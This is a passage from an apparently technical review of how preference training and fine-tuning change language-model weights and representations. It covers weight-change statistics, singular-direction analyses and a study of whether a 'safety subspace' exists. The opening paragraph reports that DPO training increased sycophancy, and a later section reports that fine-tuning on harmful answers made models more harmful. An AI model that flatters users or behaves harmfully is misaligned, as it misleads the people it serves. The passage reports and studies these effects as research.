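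The contrast between preferred and rejected answers matters as well as their content. When Blank and colleagues used SFT on the preferred answers alone, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as with DPO. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a similar difference in ability for the reasoning version of the model. Further SFT on the preferred answers lowered every score, whereas DPO on the pairs improved performance.

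Measurements inside the models also show that preference training does more than repeat SFT. *GRAFT* compares four instruction-tuned models with versions that had further preference training. By its measure, representations of value-laden concepts rotated 20 to 46 times as much as those of factual concepts, which fits the stability of truth directions. The ratio may be large partly because the factual concepts barely changed. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) follows the Tülu 3.1 pipeline and finds that the effective number of dimensions in the model's representations rises during SFT and DPO, then falls during the final reinforcement learning. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that training added new directions, because the number also goes up when the same energy is spread more evenly over existing ones.

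### How far the weights move

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured the total change in weights for base and tuned models from four families. The relative change in a weight matrix is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\lVert W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{base}}\rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The figures below are averages over each model's transformer blocks.

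| Model | Parameters | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.110 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.045 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 0.052 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.049 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7B | 0.006 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 7B | 0.140 |

Post-training changed almost every part of these networks a little. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 291 stored weight arrays changed. In the eight pairs of the main comparison, which leaves out Llama 2 and Mistral v0.1, the average cosine between base and tuned weights was above 0.99. Continued pretraining changes the weights much more. Versions of Qwen2.5 trained further on code or maths had cosines of only 0.52 to 0.75 with their base models.

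The high cosines add little information beyond the relative changes. If the change is perpendicular to the original weights, a relative change of $\epsilon$ gives a cosine of about $1-\epsilon^2/2$, so a relative change of 0.11 implies a cosine of about 0.994.

#### Is heavier RLHF the reason?

Wang links the small change in Mistral v0.3 to mostly SFT training and the large changes in Llama 3.2 to heavier RLHF, but warns that differences in architecture and data confound the comparison. The figures also give several reasons to doubt the link.

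Model size could explain much of the pattern. The change is three times as large in the smallest Qwen2.5 model as in the 7-billion-parameter one. The ratio is similar among the Llama 3 models, where the change falls steadily from 0.156 at 1 billion parameters to 0.045 at 8 billion. Mistral v0.1 and v0.3 have the same size and developer, but the change in v0.1 is 23 times as large and comparable to the change in Llama 3.2. RLHF could explain this difference only if Mistral used far more of it in 2023 than in 2024, and Wang gives no evidence that it did.

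The label "RLHF" doesn't fit Llama 3.1 well either, since Meta's published recipe uses DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Where researchers have measured the stages separately, reinforcement learning usually changes the weights less than SFT does. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. A large total change is therefore poor evidence of heavy RLHF. The learning rate and the number of training steps are more obvious explanations to check first.

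### Where the updates point

Two updates of equal size can do very different things. A singular value decomposition shows which parts of a matrix an update affects. It writes the matrix as

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where each term detects the input direction $v_i$ and writes the output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. The terms with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the directions that the matrix amplifies most.

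Zhu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning barely rotates these leading directions and tends not to change the individual weights that contribute most to them, whereas SFT rotates the directions more and tends to change those weights. Most of their models were trained on checkable rewards, but the same pattern appeared in two versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on preferences, one with DPO and the other with SimPO, a related method.

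Part of this follows from the small size of the updates, since a small change can't rotate well-separated leading directions very far, whatever the training objective. Storage precision also matters. The usual 16-bit format keeps so few digits that a weight of 0.1 has to move by about 0.00024 before its stored value changes, while a weight of 0.001 has to move by only about 0.000004. The weights behind the leading directions tend to be large, so they can look unchanged after an update that visibly changes smaller ones. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights did change.

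Their freezing experiment is stronger evidence. Training only the half of the weights most important to the leading directions gave the slowest progress of any subset they tried. Training the other half, plus any small weights from the first half, closely followed the course of ordinary reinforcement learning. This subset was about 70% of the total. The experiment shows which weights training can use to make progress, but not whether training creates new directions in the activations.

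In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) also describe instruction tuning as orderly. They find that the singular values of each matrix grow or shrink by nearly the same factor, and that its input and output directions rotate in nearly the same way. He and Cao take this as a sign that tuning keeps the subspaces from pretraining. But almost any small change would produce a matching rotation. When two singular values are close, a slight disturbance mixes their directions strongly, and by almost the same amount on the input and output sides. Comparing tuning with random changes of the same size would show how much of the pattern is specific to tuning.

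#### SFT and DPO on the same problems

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and DPO more directly by using each to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same collection of worked maths solutions, with small trainable additions to the attention matrices. The SFT and DPO updates had a cosine similarity of only about 0.06. When the ten main output directions of one update were compared with those of the other, the closest pair was typically 55° apart and the furthest pair about 90°.

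DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's, which could have changed the direction of its update. However, two SFT updates made with learning rates ten times apart still had a cosine of about 0.55, so the learning rate alone doesn't explain the cosine of 0.06 between the SFT and DPO updates. The random seed is a more serious concern in general. At a low learning rate, the updates from two SFT runs with different seeds had a cosine of just 0.07, although their leading output directions agreed almost perfectly. But the SFT and DPO runs shared a seed, and their leading output directions had an average cosine of only 0.11. Their leading input directions were much closer, at about 0.7. DPO seems to have used much the same input information as SFT but changed the output in different directions.

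DPO's update was also about 13 times smaller, yet the late-layer representations of the DPO model differed sharply from those of models trained by other methods. This comparison was between trained models, not with the starting model, so the other methods could have caused most of the difference. The maths scores are consistent with this. The starting model solved 94.0% of a standard set of school maths problems, and in one set of runs the DPO model solved 94.2% and the SFT model 87.6%. Neither method used human feedback. SFT imitated all the solutions, right or wrong, and DPO learned from pairs sorted by whether the answer was correct. Both started from an existing assistant.

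#### Reading from and writing to the residual stream

*The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) separates matrices by their role in the residual stream. The query and key matrices read from the stream to determine which tokens an attention head looks at, and the output matrices of the attention and neuron blocks write back into it. Ruscio and Thompson compared updates to the reading matrices with the 50 directions along which the activations have the most energy, and updates to the writing matrices with the 50 directions that most strongly affect next-token scores. They measured the fraction of each update that lay in the relevant subspace and divided it by the fraction expected by chance, $k/d$.

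Across 14 comparisons of base and tuned models, updates to the reading matrices had 2.08 times as much of their energy in the main activation directions as expected by chance. Updates to the writing matrices had only 1.10 times as much in the prediction directions as expected by chance. Even the larger enrichment is modest, because in a model with 4,096 dimensions, twice the chance share is 2.4% of the update's energy.

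This pattern also appeared late in the pretraining of a small model, Pythia-410M, and when the researchers continued training that model with ordinary text prediction, SFT or DPO, so it is not specific to alignment. It arises because the gradient for a matrix is a sum of products $\delta a^{\top}$, where $a$ is the matrix's input and $\delta$ is the error signal at its output. Whatever the objective, the updates to a reading matrix are built from its inputs, so they favour the directions in which those inputs are large.

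Subtracting the SFT checkpoint from the DPO checkpoint isolates the change made by preference training. In OLMo 2 7B, DPO's update to the reading matrices had 2.67 times the chance share. The total change from the base model to the DPO checkpoint had 1.70 times the chance share, almost the same as the 1.71 for SFT alone. This suggests that DPO contributed only a small part of the total change in weights, because a larger contribution would have moved the combined figure towards 2.67. In Tülu 3 all three figures were close to 2.1, so we can't use them to infer how much of the change came from DPO.

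### Do the weights contain a safety subspace?

If post-training had added a separate mechanism for safety, the weight update might contain directions that affect only safe behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the leading singular directions of the update that turned each base model into an assistant. Then they fine-tuned the assistant on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update along those directions.

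After maths training, the part of the update along the leading directions improved maths scores more than random projections with the same energy did. After harmful training, it made the model more harmful. These results support the view that the leading directions amplify whatever the model is newly trained to do. This differs slightly from the paper's summary, which says that subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour. Removing the leading directions from an update trained on a mixture of maths and harmful answers reduced both maths ability and harmfulness, so it did not selectively protect against harm.

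Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with one another and found that the harmful update overlapped most with the maths update. If the updates shared a safety subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, since they push safety in opposite directions. The results were the same for a model given safety training with DPO alone.

The activation experiment used 5,000 prompts from each of one maths dataset and two harmful ones, and compared the main subspaces of their activations. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with maths. This is good evidence against a separate region of activation space for harmful text, but it doesn't rule out a refusal or harmfulness direction. Suppose two sets of activations vary along the same twenty directions, and their averages differ slightly along one more. Their main subspaces would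 overlap almost perfectly, but the difference in means would still separate the sets. The weight experiments have a similar limit, because the directions that account for most of an update may not include the one that matters for refusal.

### Why a small weight change can create a new direction

Small and simple weight changes might seem to favour the view that tuning reuses old concepts. They don't. Let $v$ be a unit direction that already represents harm, and let $n$ be a unit direction that the base model never uses. Add a single term to one weight matrix:

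$$W'=W+\alpha\,n v^{\top},\qquad W'h=Wh+\alpha\,(v\cdot h)\,n.$$

The change has rank one, the lowest possible, but the layer now adds a new direction $n$ to its output in proportion to the harm in its input.

The change can also be tiny by the usual measures. Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and all its singular values are 1, so its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{4096}=64$. With $\alpha=1$, the relative change is $1/64\approx0.016$, about the same as in Qwen2.5 7B, and the cosine between old and new weights is about 0.9999. But for an input that points along $v$, the new component is as long as the entire original output. Real activations point only partly along any one concept, so the effect in one layer is smaller, but many layers can add to the same new direction.

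Experiments show that rank-one changes can have large effects. Ruscio and Thompson computed a direction from the output vectors of a set of target words, such as the names of capitals, and halved its contribution in every writing matrix. The probability of the target words fell by a factor of about 20 to 30 on average in two base models, and by a factor of about 7 to 17 in six of eight tuned checkpoints. Random directions at the same nominal strength had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that rank-one additions to the weights can match full reinforcement learning.

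Real post-training updates are more complex. In Qwen2.5, Wang found that approximating an update to within 5% took so many directions that storing them usually required more space than storing the original matrices. But an error of 5% of an update's length is only 0.25% of its energy (its squared length), so this strict test counts many weak directions. A few strong directions could still make up most of the update.

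We therefore can't tell which kind of change an update made from its rank and size alone. If $n$ in the formula is replaced with a direction for a concept the base model already uses, the update becomes redistribution. If the update instead adds a term $\alpha\,w c^{\top}$ to a later layer, where $c$ is an existing concept and $w$ promotes refusals, it changes only that concept's effect. All three updates have the same rank and can have the same size. To tell them apart, we have to run the base model on text and check whether its activations already vary along $n$.

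Weights can also change a lot without changing what the model computes. Wang shuffled the order of the neurons in one block of Qwen2.5 1.5B, together with their connections. The cosine between the neuron weights of the base and tuned models fell from about 1 to 0.002, but the block's output stayed the same apart from rounding error.
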